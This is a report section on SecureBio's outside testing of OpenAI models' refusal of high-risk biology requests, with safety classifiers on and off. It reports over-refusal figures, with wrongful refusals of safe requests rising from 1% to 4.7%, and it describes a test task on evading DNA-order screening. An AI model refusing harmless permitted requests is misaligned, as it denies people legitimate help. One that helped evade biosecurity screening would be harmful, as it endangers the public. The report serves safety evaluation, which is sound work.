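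### Outside tests with the classifiers on and off

SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tests whether OpenAI's models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems SecureBio has tested refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests.

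SecureBio's 66% and OpenAI's 94.8% recall in biology measure different things. SecureBio labels the request, and an answer to a high-risk request may contain nothing dangerous. OpenAI measures recall against its own list of prohibited content, which may not cover everything SecureBio wants a model to refuse. Either number alone would give the wrong impression of the system.

OpenAI reports that, on the same test, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of high-risk requests and answered 95.3% of harmless ones. Wrongful refusals therefore rose from 1% to 4.7%. These rates reflect both the model and the classifiers, and some of the change in SecureBio's results probably comes from the model, which had become more cautious. In OpenAI's tests without classifiers, the share of safe replies to severe biology requests rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra, and wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

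SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes closer to separating the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. SecureBio tested versions of one model that had the same weights but different safeguards, using a task about evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment, so at first the classifiers must have caused most of the refusals, whether by checking prompts or responses.

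After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even with the classifiers off, so the classifiers had nothing to block.
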